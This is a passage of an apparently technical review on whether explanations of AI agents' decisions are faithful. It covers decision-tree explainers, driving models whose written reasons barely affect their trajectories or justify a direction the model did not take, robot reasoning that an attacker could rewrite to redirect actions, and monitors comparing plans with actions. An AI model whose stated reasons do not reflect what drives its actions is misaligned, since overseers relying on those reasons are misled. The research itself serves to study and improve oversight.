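Unlike rationale generation, the decision-tree method of Zhang and colleagues uses other decisions by the agent it explains. They used the DAgger algorithm to train the tree to imitate the agent. DAgger repeatedly adds examples from situations that the partly trained tree reaches, labelled with the agent's choices there. This requires a way to find out what the agent would do in new situations.

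In the simulated rescue mission, the researchers could check the explanations directly because they had written the agents' policies. Agents following the "Rescue" policy cleared rubble and helped victims as soon as they found them. "Search" agents explored every room first, and "Fixed" agents moved in a set pattern and ignored everything else. GPT-4 explained their moves with the decision path (the tree's chain of rules for that move), with a sample of the agent's situations and moves, or with neither. An expert scored 20 explanations for each combination. The table shows how often the explanations named the right strategy. For Rescue and Search, it uses the most useful cases, which are ambiguous ones like the engineer robot's move east, where both policies produce the same move now but different moves at the next step.

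| Agent's policy | Decision path | Sample of moves | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the decision path, GPT-4 treated the agent as if it were following the Rescue policy, so it did fairly well when that was true and failed completely when the agent was searching, like an explainer that always outputs "wet floor". Twenty cases are too few to estimate the percentages precisely, but the gap between 18 correct and none is far too large to be due to chance. In the middle column, the sampled moves contained evidence about the agent's policy, but GPT-4 did not use it well enough to overcome its default. An explainer may therefore perform well below the limit set by the independence argument, and the form in which it receives the evidence matters.

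Explanations sometimes identified the agent's strategy much more reliably than its immediate goal. In the ambiguous Search cases, explanations based on the decision path identified the strategy 90% of the time but the room the agent was heading for only 35% of the time. The gap is not a general rule, since the corresponding figure for the goal under Rescue was 85%. But the Search result shows that an explainer can describe an agent's strategy correctly and still be wrong about a particular move.

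GPT-4's accuracy at prediction and explanation also diverged in the Fixed cases. Given sampled moves, it predicted the agent's next action 65% of the time but named the agent's strategy only 5% of the time. It detected the repeated moves north and south but did not identify the reason for them. Given the decision path, it predicted the next action only 40% of the time but named the strategy 80% of the time.

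Even if the tree imitated the agent perfectly, the agent might compute its choices differently. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not represent the actual decision process. They argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough for its purpose, just as people use rough ideas of what others are thinking to plan their own actions. This defence is reasonable if users want to predict the agent, but weaker if they want to find out why it failed, because the tree may follow a different rule from the agent in unsampled situations.

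The researchers also tested 29 people, who predicted the agent's next move more accurately with explanations based on the decision path than with explanations based on sampled moves, a plain transcript of the path or no explanation. They were about as accurate with explanations written by a human expert. But when asked which explanation was more helpful, they showed no significant preference for those based on the decision path over those based on sampled moves. In interviews, some participants said they had noticed that the explanations based on sampled moves did not fit the agent's strategy, but accepted them because the explanations could have been right for a different policy.

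Participants also marked statements they thought were false or illogical. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the odds of a participant marking an explanation were 1.62 times as high when it contained an invented fact, where 1 would mean no ability to tell. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.26 to 10, so the result is compatible with either no ability or a considerable one. The researchers concluded that people cannot reliably detect invented facts, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether that is true.

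*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, gives more evidence that invented facts don't put people off. In it, 40 people made 1,106 comparisons. Half of the explanations based on sampled moves contained an invented fact or faulty reasoning, but these were no less popular than the other half. People may have missed the errors, or they may not have minded them.

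In a smaller test, ten people could question the language model about its explanations. Many of them expected the agent to clear rubble as soon as it found any, which was also the model's default assumption. They found the conversation useful mainly when the agent surprised them by exploring instead. If listeners share an explainer's default assumption, its most likely mistake is also the one they are least likely to question.

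The wording of a request can reinforce an explainer's assumption that the planner acted correctly, even when the explainer has access to the planner's internal state. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), which tested language models given the internal beliefs of an agent managing an energy grid, notes that asking why the agent chose an action presupposes that the action was correct. Asking whether the action fitted the situation would allow the explainer to answer that it did not.

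Since many observations of an agent mainly reveal its dispositions, another approach is to explain only those. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, describes a system that turns records of an agent's behaviour into text and has a language model summarise the agent's strategies, goals and typical failures. The system summarises long records in stages and combines several candidate summaries into one to reduce the effect of random variation in wording. The summaries closely matched experts' analyses, and users strongly preferred them to selected demonstrations of the agent's behaviour. But Admoni warns that faithfulness becomes harder to assess as summaries become more abstract and fluent. "The robot usually avoids water" is a claim about many trips, so a listener can't check it by watching one.

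### Testing knowledge of the environment

Researchers can also test whether an explainer understands the environment in which the planner acts. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) did this with a model checker, a program that analyses every reachable state of a formally described environment. For each state, it calculates the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal and how that probability changes with each available action. Because these results are exact, Gross and Spieker could grade a language model's answers without human judges or another language model.

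The researchers used seven small environments, including a slippery grid with holes, the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, a stock-trading task and a dam with uncertain inflow. The questions covered the best and worst actions, which of two states was safer, and whether a set of states included a dead end from which the goal was unreachable. They mostly chose questions they expected to be hard, such as when two options were almost equally good.

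Qwen3.5, a model that reasons step by step, averaged 85%. Gemma 4 31B averaged 70%, and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B averaged 43%, below the 51% for random answers. Gemma 3 1B did worse than chance only on this harder set of questions. On randomly selected questions it scored 55%, about the same as guessing. Even Qwen3.5 was uneven, scoring 99% on the river puzzle but 59% on scheduling jobs before a deadline.

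These results matter for explanations that make claims about consequences. "I went right because the left corridor leads to a dead end" can't be a good explanation if the left corridor doesn't lead to one, unless the planner made the same mistake. Gross and Spieker go further, arguing that any explanation of a policy is made up of claims of this kind, so success on such questions is necessary for faithfulness. But "the planner chose the shorter corridor" makes no claim about which action is best, and an explainer that reads the planner's scores could report it correctly even if it couldn't tell whether the choice was good.

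Success is not sufficient for faithfulness, because the test covers the environment and not the policy's computation. At the original fork, right is the best action whether the planner scores length, water or both, so an explainer that answers "right" is marked correct even if it doesn't know which planner chose it. Gross and Spieker note that the same method could test questions about a particular policy. That would show whether the explainer knows where the policy leads, but the correct answers would still be the same for any two planners that always choose the same actions.

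## When the explanation is written before the action, does the action depend on it?

An explanation based only on a planner's behaviour is a guess at the planner's reasons. Some driving models instead generate the explanation first, then compute the trajectory with that text as part of the input. A sentence such as "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down" could then be part of the decision, but the model also receives the camera images and the car's recent motion, which may determine the trajectory on their own. Researchers have tested whether the trajectory depends on the text by leaving the text out of training, by rewriting it before the model computes the trajectory, and by changing the scene it describes.

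### Three routes from text to trajectory

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four driving models that between them connect text to trajectory in three ways. The most direct connection is in AutoVLA, which generates its reasoning as text, then continues the same sequence with tokens that represent physical movements. It predicts each movement token from all the tokens before it, so changing a word in the reasoning changes the input to every movement prediction.

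The two Alpamayo models have a separate trajectory module. The language part first writes one sentence that gives a decision and its cause, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." The trajectory module then starts from random numbers ε and gradually turns them into a path. During training it receives mixtures of noise and a recorded action a,

zₜ = (1 − t)ε + ta,

and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the action. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the module can draw on everything the language part has processed at each layer: the images, the car's motion history, the prompt and the sentence. Nothing in this design forces it to use the sentence. The basic training objectives don't either, because one rewards the language part for reproducing a reference sentence and the other rewards the module for reproducing the recorded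 action. A module that worked out the path from the images and motion history alone could satisfy its objective.

The planner in *ORION* (2025) never receives the language model's text. The language model answers questions about the scene and then generates a special planning token. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) describes how a separate planner converts this token's vector of 4,096 numbers into candidate trajectories. The text can affect the path only by changing that vector. In the evaluation described in that paper, a navigation command selects which candidate the system keeps, and the language model doesn't receive the command. If the command determines whether the car goes left or right, the text can give the reason for that choice only by chance.

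In all three designs, the images can influence the path without passing through the text. The strict causal formula of Foutter and colleagues rules this out. The designs therefore allow the path to depend on the text but don't guarantee that it does.

### Training without the text

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models with and without particular inputs and compared how well they planned. For this they built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples covering 61 kinds of situation from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded human driving. Each sample separates the camera images from what the researchers call priors, meaning the car's current state, recent motion and navigation goal.

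GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each sample. It was given the annotated scene and the path the human driver then took, and had to explain that path. Reviewers checked about 5,000 of the texts and had only two redone. The training text is therefore an observer's account of what a person did, much like the sentences Kim and colleagues used for their driving explanations.

The table gives scores out of 100 for three-second plans by models built on Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. The open-loop score compares the plan with the human driver's path. The closed-loop score comes from a simulation in which the model drives and the other traffic does not react to it.

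| What the model was given or trained to write | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, images, all priors | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images, all priors | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| All priors only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Reasoning, images, priors without motion history | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Reasoning, images, priors without history or current state | 57.7 | 81.3 |
| Reasoning, images, no priors | 54.6 | 79.2 |

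Training the model to write reasons and giving it visual input each made almost no difference to its scores, but removing the priors lowered them by up to 38 points. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second vision-language model and in OmniDrive, an existing driving model. A further round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded accurate positions and speeds and correct formatting, slightly lowered the full model's scores. They proposed that the reasoning is a by-product of training and that the plan comes mainly from the priors, and called this the "Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis".

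Comparing separately trained models isn't enough to establish whether a model's plan depends on the reasons it writes. A model might rely on its reasons even if another model learned to plan equally well without them. Manalu and colleagues criticise Song and colleagues' study on these grounds, but the study also included a more direct test. Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the reason-writing model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model continue. Its scores fell by only about 0.2 points. Had the car followed the substituted decisions, it would presumably have driven much worse. But they replaced only the decision, so the model could still have been following the rest of its original reasoning.

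Replacing the images with contradictory ones had just as little effect, which points to a limitation of the study. If a model with no images scores as well as one with images, the test mostly rewards three-second plans that continue the car's present motion, which leaves little for reasoning to contribute. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce a model whose text has no effect on its plans, but they are weaker evidence about situations where road conditions require a change of plan.

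In another, more convincing test, the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's reported motion history, so that a car that had been merging from the left appeared to have been merging from the right. They left the images unchanged. The planned manoeuvre consistently switched sides, but in every output they inspected from the model trained with reinforcement learning, the explanation still justified the original direction. The motion history had determined the car's direction, although the stated reason was based on the visible scene.

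### Rewriting the text

Manalu and colleagues kept the scene fixed, edited each model's own text and had the model compute the path again. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, a dataset of annotated driving scenes, and 349 recorded events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. They made five kinds of edit:

- **Delete** removes the text.
- **Filler** replaces it with the same number of meaningless tokens.
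- **Mistake** has another language model rewrite the decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right.
- **Negate** reverses the decision with a fixed template, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to driving on because the way is clear.
- **Swap** inserts a decision from a different scene.

A model might react to any change of wording, so the researchers also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning. Let a₀ be the path computed from the original text, a₁ the path after an edit, a₂ the path after the paraphrase, and D the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. The effect of the edit is

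Δ = D(a₁, a₀) − D(a₂, a₀).

If an edit moves the path by 0.7 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2 m, the effect is 0.5 m. For comparison, the researchers measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the averages in metres.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
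| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than putting the wrong decision in it. Averaged over both models, deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path 15.7% as far as blanking the cameras did, compared with 3.3% for the three edits that changed the decision. In ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on both datasets, so it isn't specific to one set of scenes.

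How the researchers made the edits may account for part of this. In AutoVLA they changed only the block that gives the reason for the action. In ORION they changed only the justification that follows a recommended action, and the recommendation itself apparently stayed in the input. In the Alpamayo models they replaced the whole sentence, which left no other written statement of the original decision.

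Alpamayo 1.5 was the most sensitive to meaning. The three changes of decision moved its path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. Yet deleting the sentence had almost exactly the same effect as paraphrasing it. These results would make sense if the sentence normally repeats what the trajectory module can already get from its other inputs. Deleting the sentence would then remove no information, while a false sentence would conflict with the images and change the path. On this reading, the sentence can influence the path but usually contributes very little to it.

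Alpamayo-R1 has the same architecture as Alpamayo 1.5 but reacted strongly only to the rewritten decision. According to Manalu and colleagues, the version of R1 they tested had only supervised training, whereas Alpamayo 1.5 also had reinforcement learning. That may explain the difference, but they didn't test it separately.

Whether 19% is small depends on how much the edits should have changed the path. The rewritten decisions moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by 2.1 m on average. An Alpamayo plan lasts roughly 6.4 seconds, in which a car travelling at a steady 10 m/s covers 64 m. If the car instead brakes at 3 m/s², it stops after about 17 m. Changing "stop" to "drive on" should therefore move the end of the path by about 47 m, far more than 2.1 m. But reversing a nudge around a parked truck might move the path by only a couple of metres at its widest point.

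The averages combine both kinds of edit. The same average could also come from a small shift in every scene or from paths that fully follow the new instruction in about one scene in twenty. The second case would be a much more serious risk for anyone relying on the text to correct the car. Because D measures distance without direction, a path that moved the opposite way from the new instruction would also count as an effect.

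### Removing the object that the text cites

The same researchers also tested whether the explanations respond to changes in the scene. They identified the object each model's text gave as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and erased it from the camera images along with its shadows and reflections. Five people rated the chosen erasing method 4.61 out of 5 on average for realism and completeness. The final sets contained 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model then produced a new text and path.

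The new explanations no longer mentioned the erased object, so they depend on the images. But the new path did not always match the new decision. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 first generated a decision to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it generated a decision to nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the path stayed roughly the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of this failure but no rate, so it is unclear how common it is.

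### Text that matches and text that matters

An unedited explanation should at least match the direction of the planned path. Manalu and colleagues checked which side the path ended on in every scene where a model's text specified left or right.

| Model and dataset | Direction agrees | Typical gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
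| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA also agreed with its own text in 66 of 74 scenes on PhysicalAI-AV. The Alpamayo models did no better than a coin toss.

These figures rank the models in almost the reverse order of the editing results. AutoVLA's text matches its path, but changing the decision in the text barely changes the path. The driving instruction in AutoVLA's input could explain both findings. If the instruction is to turn left, the text and the path can both follow it without either depending on the other. A judge who checked only for consistency would rate AutoVLA's stated direction well.

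In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, rewriting the text moves the path more than in the other models, but the stated direction doesn't predict where the path ends. The text can affect the path without describing it correctly. For example, a sentence about nudging left might make the car slow down, or shift a path that still ends on the right.

The evidence for this second combination is weaker, because the end of the path is a poor test of whether the car nudged. *Alpamayo-R1* defines a nudge within a lane as a temporary offset to give an obstacle more room, and a nudge across the lane line as a brief crossing followed by a return. A car that nudges left and returns to the middle of its lane may end up on neither side, or on whichever side the road bends. The gap of 0.01 m is what one would expect if many of the sentences described such manoeuvres. AutoVLA's gap of 7 m suggests that its sentences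 mostly described turns or other large movements, which the endpoint captures well. Measuring the greatest sideways offset from the lane centre would be a fairer test of Alpamayo. Without that measurement, 71 out of 155 isn't a reliable estimate of how often its explanations are true.

### Why one benchmark found no effect

*CausalDriveBench* reports that the text has no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5's path, but this finding comes from a single scene, in which a car accelerates through a green light. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with five alternatives, which called for caution, emergency braking, faster acceleration, a left turn or a right turn. The plotted paths stayed close together, even when the researchers hid the images and the motion history.

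Removing the text had almost no effect in either study. Changing it gave different results, which is unsurprising given how much the methods differ. Manalu and colleagues measured average distances over hundreds of events, and an average effect of 0.6 m could include many scenes with no effect. An effect of that size may also be hard to see on a plot. They used NVIDIA's own data, in the format the model was built for, whereas *CausalDriveBench* used scenes from another dataset, nuScenes. Manalu and colleagues' edits were also closer to the model's usual sentences. Neither study shows which of these differences matters, but one scene can't support the benchmark's claim that the trajectory module "never" reads the reasoning.

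Some of the benchmark's other results also fit poorly with that claim. Models had to predict a new path after a described change, such as a traffic light turning red. Alpamayo 1.5 returned essentially its path for the original scene in 34% of cases, so the words in its prompt did make a difference in most cases. But the path changed meaningfully in the right direction in only 16.8% of cases, and some of the changes may be due to the unfamiliar format of the task, since most of the questions were about a path in the past.

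Tests of OpenREAD, another driving model, suggest how text that can affect the path may still not do so. When the model had the images, the five alternative texts had no visible effect on its path. When the researchers hid the images, the paths began to spread apart, and they spread further when the researchers hid the motion history too. The text seems to influence this model's path only when better evidence is missing. These tests also used only that same scene.

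The main part of *CausalDriveBench* uses 7,285 questions about driving scenes to test whether models can identify which objects matter. It separates objects that affect the car now from those that soon could and those that are merely visible. For example, a green light may be the reason the car proceeds, while a parked car beside the road has no effect. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, although the benchmark counts answers in the wrong format as errors. The model scored 32.7% on questions about merely visible objects. A model with this weakness could easily cite a conspicuous object in its explanation that had nothing to do with the decision.

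Across the 13 models tested, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the planned paths (r = −0.1), so the researchers describe language and planning as decoupled. But a correlation across models can't show whether the text affects the path within any one model. A model's path could depend on its text and still be inaccurate because the text was wrong.

### Robot arms

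Experiments with robot arms provide some evidence that actions can depend on written reasoning. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) notes that earlier robot models gained little from such reasoning, which raises the question of whether it affects decisions at all. The paper found that reasoning helps only under two conditions, one of which is that the model generates text word by word but produces the components of a movement in parallel.

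*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested that model by replacing its reasoning before it acted. One question was which object the robot would go for if the instruction named one and the reasoning named another. As the title indicates, changing the reasoning could change the robot's behaviour. This dependence helps an operator who wants to correct a plan by rewriting it, but it gives the same control to an attacker who can replace the text.

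*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) studied both driving and robot manipulation. When the model had to write its reasoning before acting, changing that reasoning strongly affected the decision, so a weak link between text and action is not inevitable. Written reasoning improved weaker models but gave stronger ones no benefit or even harmed them.

The bypass seen in driving models also occurs in other robot models. *ARC* (2026) reports that a model can learn to produce the required text while still predicting its actions from the images. Training on texts that link each action to its intended effect made the action module attend more to the words, but this doesn't prove that the words changed the action.

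*Do What You Say* (2025) defines a "faithfulness gap" in robots as a mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome. This is different from whether the robot's actions depend on the plan. A robot that plans to lift a mug, tries to lift it and drops it has a gap under this definition, even though the plan may have controlled every movement.

### Does a report have to cause the action?

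A driving model's text could be accurate without affecting the car's path, just as an explanation written after the decision could be. Suppose the language part decides to slow down for a pedestrian while processing the images, and that internal decision then shapes both the sentence and the path. Overwriting the sentence would leave the path unchanged, even though the original sentence reported the decision faithfully. The small effects that Manalu and colleagues measured are therefore not enough to show that the explanations are false.

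A report of this kind would still have to change when the real reason changes. The text clearly failed that standard when Song and colleagues mirrored the motion history, because the path switched sides and the text didn't. The result with the erased truck is more ambiguous. Alpamayo 1.5's explanation no longer mentioned the truck, but the path stayed the same, which suggests that the truck had not been the reason. But the truck could also have been one of two sufficient causes of the path, just as there were two sufficient causes for the choice made by the robot with the water penalty at the original fork.

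Other evidence gives more support for treating the text as a report of the action. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites an experiment by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs. The path deviated 5.3 times as much when the text changed as when it stayed the same. They did not edit the text, so the disturbance could have changed both outputs independently. A change in the text could still warn an operator that the path has changed, whether or not the text caused it. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) considers a similar check for robots, in which a monitor compares the written plan with the action while the robot is working.

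The Alpamayo-R1 paper, however, claims that written reasoning does more than report decisions accurately. It lists "human-readable decision rationales" among the benefits, and says that the decisions in the reasoning should "directly condition or control" the trajectory. The overwriting tests are the right way to check that claim. The paper's own evidence includes planning accuracy up to 12% better on difficult cases than that of a model that outputs only trajectories. This shows that the reasoning is what Foutter and colleagues call functional, meaning that it improves performance, but learning to write explanations could improve the network's internal representations even if the trajectory module later did not use the words.

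In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 130 methods for reasoning in autonomous driving, other NVIDIA researchers (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warn that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner or action module produced the action. They argue that such reasoning should be tested by its connection to the action, not just its coherence.

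## What can an explainer say when it can read the plan?

An explainer needs some record of the planner's decision. Some planners produce a plan of named objects and actions, which a simple program can turn into sentences. Others leave a search tree full of numbers, or only the activations of a neural network. As the record gets harder to read, the explainer can say less, and it can usually still report the plan when it can no longer give the reasons for it.

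### Symbolic plans

A symbolic planner works with facts and actions that engineers have named. Each action definition lists the conditions that must hold beforehand and the effects that follow. For example, grasping a parcel might require the robot to be where the parcel is, and the effect is that the robot holds the parcel. When one action's effect meets a condition that a later action requires, planning researchers call the connection a causal link.

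*PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022) generates text from these definitions without a language model. An engineer tags each action with a verb, a subject and phrases such as "from the" and "to the". The program fills in the names from the plan, conjugates the verb and joins sentences about causally linked actions. For example, if going to the office entrance lets the robot pick up the post, which then lets it deliver the post, the text connects all three steps. The program can also shorten a plan by merging steps, such as replacing moves from A to B, B to C and C to D with one move from A to D. When a user asks why the robot grasped a sheet of paper, the program answers that this will let the robot put the paper on the office shelf later.

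The program builds its sentences only from the plan and the tags, so it can't add something that merely sounds plausible. A wrong tag would produce a wrong sentence every time, so an engineer could find the error.

Canal and colleagues showed 42 people two descriptions of the same plan, a step-by-step list and a summary that included the causal links, and asked why particular actions were in the plan. More than 80% answered correctly with the summary, compared with about half with the list. This shows that people could read and use the sentences, but it is weak evidence that they understood the planner, because the summary contained the answers.

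Some participants still wanted reasons beyond causal links. A link gives the purpose of an action, which is often not enough to explain why the planner chose it over an alternative. At the fork, "I will take the right corridor so that I can deliver the parcel" is true, but the left corridor leads to the same room, so the same link would have justified going left. The program also computes the links from the finished plan, so two planners that reach the same plan for different reasons get the same text.

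### Search trees

Monte Carlo tree search does record alternatives, keeping a visit count and an average value for each branch in its tree of possible actions. It repeatedly follows a path through the tree, favouring branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. Each time, it extends the path by a step, estimates the value of the result and updates the counts and averages along the path. If the robot at the fork planned this way, "I went right because the right corridor scored better" could be a true reason, and anyone with the tree could check it.

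Answering questions about a real search tree is difficult because the tree is large and users ask in ordinary language. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for a planner that assigns vehicles to passengers' trip requests. A language model first classifies each question as being about a specific decision or about how the planner works in general. For general questions, the system retrieves passages from a 3,000-word knowledge base. For specific ones, the language model selects one of 26 question types and translates the user's words into variables and a logical formula.

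An ordinary program then evaluates the formula on the tree. Some questions need a single value from one node, and others need an average over many nodes. Comparisons between two branches use computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures, such as "the vehicle stays within its capacity on every path from this point." Finally, a language model receives the question and the results and writes the answer.

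An and colleagues tested the system on 620 questions with known answers. They used FactCC, an automatic check of factual consistency, and BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference answer.

| System | FactCC | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 alone | 25.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 with the tree-checking system | 67.9% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o alone | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT with the tree-checking system | 72.1% | 88.5% |

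The improvement is large, but the three-page paper doesn't say how much of the tree the unaided models were given. If they were given little, the comparison mainly shows that a model can't describe a tree it wasn't given. There was also no test with users.

More than a quarter of the full system's answers still failed the consistency check. The check makes mistakes, but some of the failures are probably real. Since evaluating a formula on a tree is exact, these errors likely arise when a language model classifies the question, writes the formula or words the answer. An answer can also describe the tree accurately but address a different question from the one the user asked.

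Two other projects divide the work differently. Lu and colleagues dropped the formal logic, because engineers have to rewrite it whenever the planning problem changes, and had the language model work from the tree's statistics. This makes the system easier to reuse, but the language model has to interpret the numbers correctly itself. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025) fills fixed sentence templates with search data from a game-playing program. The researchers found the results repetitive and too technical, and suggest using a language model only to reword them. The rewording would be easier to check, because each sentence has to match one template sentence rather than a whole tree.

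Even a perfect reading of the tree has two limits. The first is that the search runs most of its simulations on the branches it favours. If it ran 1,000 simulations at the fork and only 40 went left, the tree contains little evidence about the left corridor, which is the branch a user wants to know about when they ask "why not left?"

The other limit is that the tree may not show why the positions at the ends of its branches have the values they do. In the vehicle-assignment task, the planner's records include pick-up times and the number of passengers on board, so an explainer can trace a low value to a late pick-up. Chess and Go programs in the AlphaZero family instead use a neural network to value the positions they reach. Suppose such a program rejects a knight move because, five moves later, the network gives the position a value of 0.3, where 1 is a certain win. If the line ended in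 checkmate, the tree would contain the reason for the low value. Here it contains only the five moves and the number, so an explainer can't use it to confirm that the network produced 0.3 because "the king would be too exposed".

### Chess engines

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, looked for such reasons inside the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero. They took their list of concepts from Stockfish 8, an older engine that scores positions on features such as king safety, mobility and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop).

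For each concept, they had Stockfish score 200,000 positions and kept the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest. They recorded Leela's activations on these positions in the last layer before its outputs, then trained a linear classifier on the activations to separate the high-scoring positions from the low-scoring ones. The classifier amounts to a direction w in activation space, and the classifier's score for a position with activations h is the dot product w · h. On new positions, the classifiers were right 91% of the time on average, ranging from 74% for White's queens to nearly 100% for rooks.

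To comment on a move, the system computes how much each concept's score changes:

Δ = w · h(after) − w · h(before).

It gives GPT-4o the concepts that changed most, the engine's evaluation of the move, and a list of the attacks on the board. In one example, the concepts for a queen move included Black's passed pawns, and the comment explained that the queen supported the advance of a passed pawn.

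Five experienced club-level players rated comments on 50 moves without help from an engine. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Source of the comments | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on a chess forum | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o with engine evaluation | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o with evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

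Concepts helped much more than the engine's evaluation alone, mainly by preventing simple errors. GPT-4o on its own mentioned illegal moves or pieces that weren't on the board in 46% of its comments, compared with 28% when it was given the evaluation and 20% when it was given concepts as well. But the rate of wrong judgements about how good the move or position was hardly changed, at 32%, 30% and 34%. This is surprising, because the prompt included the engine's evaluation in the last two cases. Either GPT-4o often failed to report a judgement it had been given, or the reviewers, who are far weaker than the engine, sometimes marked a correct judgement as wrong.

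These comments are not explanations of the engine's decisions. The moves came from games between people, so the engine acted as an expert consultant rather than as the player. If someone applied the method to the engine's own moves, the changes in concept scores would show what the engine's activations register about a move, but not which change made the engine prefer it. Rejected moves also change king safety and mobility. (Whether a network uses a concept that a classifier can read from it is a separate question.)

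Kim and colleagues also had a language model grade comments, with the engine's evaluation as guidance. The model gave unaided GPT-4o's comments 0.79 for relevance, whereas the human reviewers gave them 0.49. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) calls this kind of grading circular, because the grader has the same weaknesses in chess as the model it grades. It instead splits a comment into single claims and checks the factual ones with chess software. This can confirm that a knight attacks a rook, and so that the comment is faithful to the board, but not that the attack influenced the engine.

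A more recent system gives the language model the engine's activations directly. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 1,024 numbers from the second-to-last layer of a newer version of Leela. A small network converts them into 32 vectors that a 14-billion-parameter language model processes alongside its text. The researchers first trained only the converter, so that the language model could name the engine's preferred move. They then trained the converter and the language model by reinforcement learning on six chess tasks, including commentary, and left the engine unchanged.

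For comparison, the researchers trained an otherwise identical system that received only a text summary of the engine's output, including its top moves with their probabilities and values. The system with activations scored 0.75 for commentary, and the text-only system scored 0.40. When they filled the same 32 slots with a different network's encoding of the board, the score was 0.29, so the benefit came from the engine's activations and not just from having extra input. Twelve strong players compared comments from the two trained systems and preferred those based on activations in 72% of 180 judgements.

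Harini S I and colleagues describe this as giving language models "faithful access" to the engine. Their tests support the weaker claim that activations contain information useful for commentary but missing from a short text summary. A language model graded the commentary, so the circularity objection applies here too. The reinforcement learning also based its rewards on each task's evaluation metric, so it trained the system to produce comments that score well. Neither the grades nor the players' preferences could show whether a stated reason had affected the engine's evaluation.

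In one test, they gave the system the same position, which contained a checkmate threat, while varying the playing strength named in the instruction. The language model's attention to the engine's activations concentrated on the mating pattern at a rating of 2000 but spread over the pieces' material value at 1100, even though the engine's state was the same in both cases. Adapting to the audience is useful in a commentator, but it means that a comment's emphasis may reflect the instruction rather than what mattered most to the engine.

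### Latent plans

A Dreamer-type agent predicts the future as vectors with no built-in meaning, unlike a chess engine, which works on a board that people can see. Barker and Leonetti use a system called Somniloquy to translate these vectors into sentences.

The training data come from a simulator. As the agent explores, the system stores the agent's observations and the simulator's record of the true situation, such as where each object is. A rule-based program, the narrator, turns the simulator's record of a short stretch of experience into a description. The world model turns the observations from the same stretch into a sequence of latent states. A transformer encoder reads this sequence, and a decoder learns to produce the narrator's description one word at a time. After training, the system can describe a rollout of 16 imagined states before the agent moves, without needing the simulator's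 record.

The narrator determines what the translator can express. If the narrator's rules don't cover wet floors, the translator's vocabulary doesn't include the word "wet", even if the latent state represents water perfectly.

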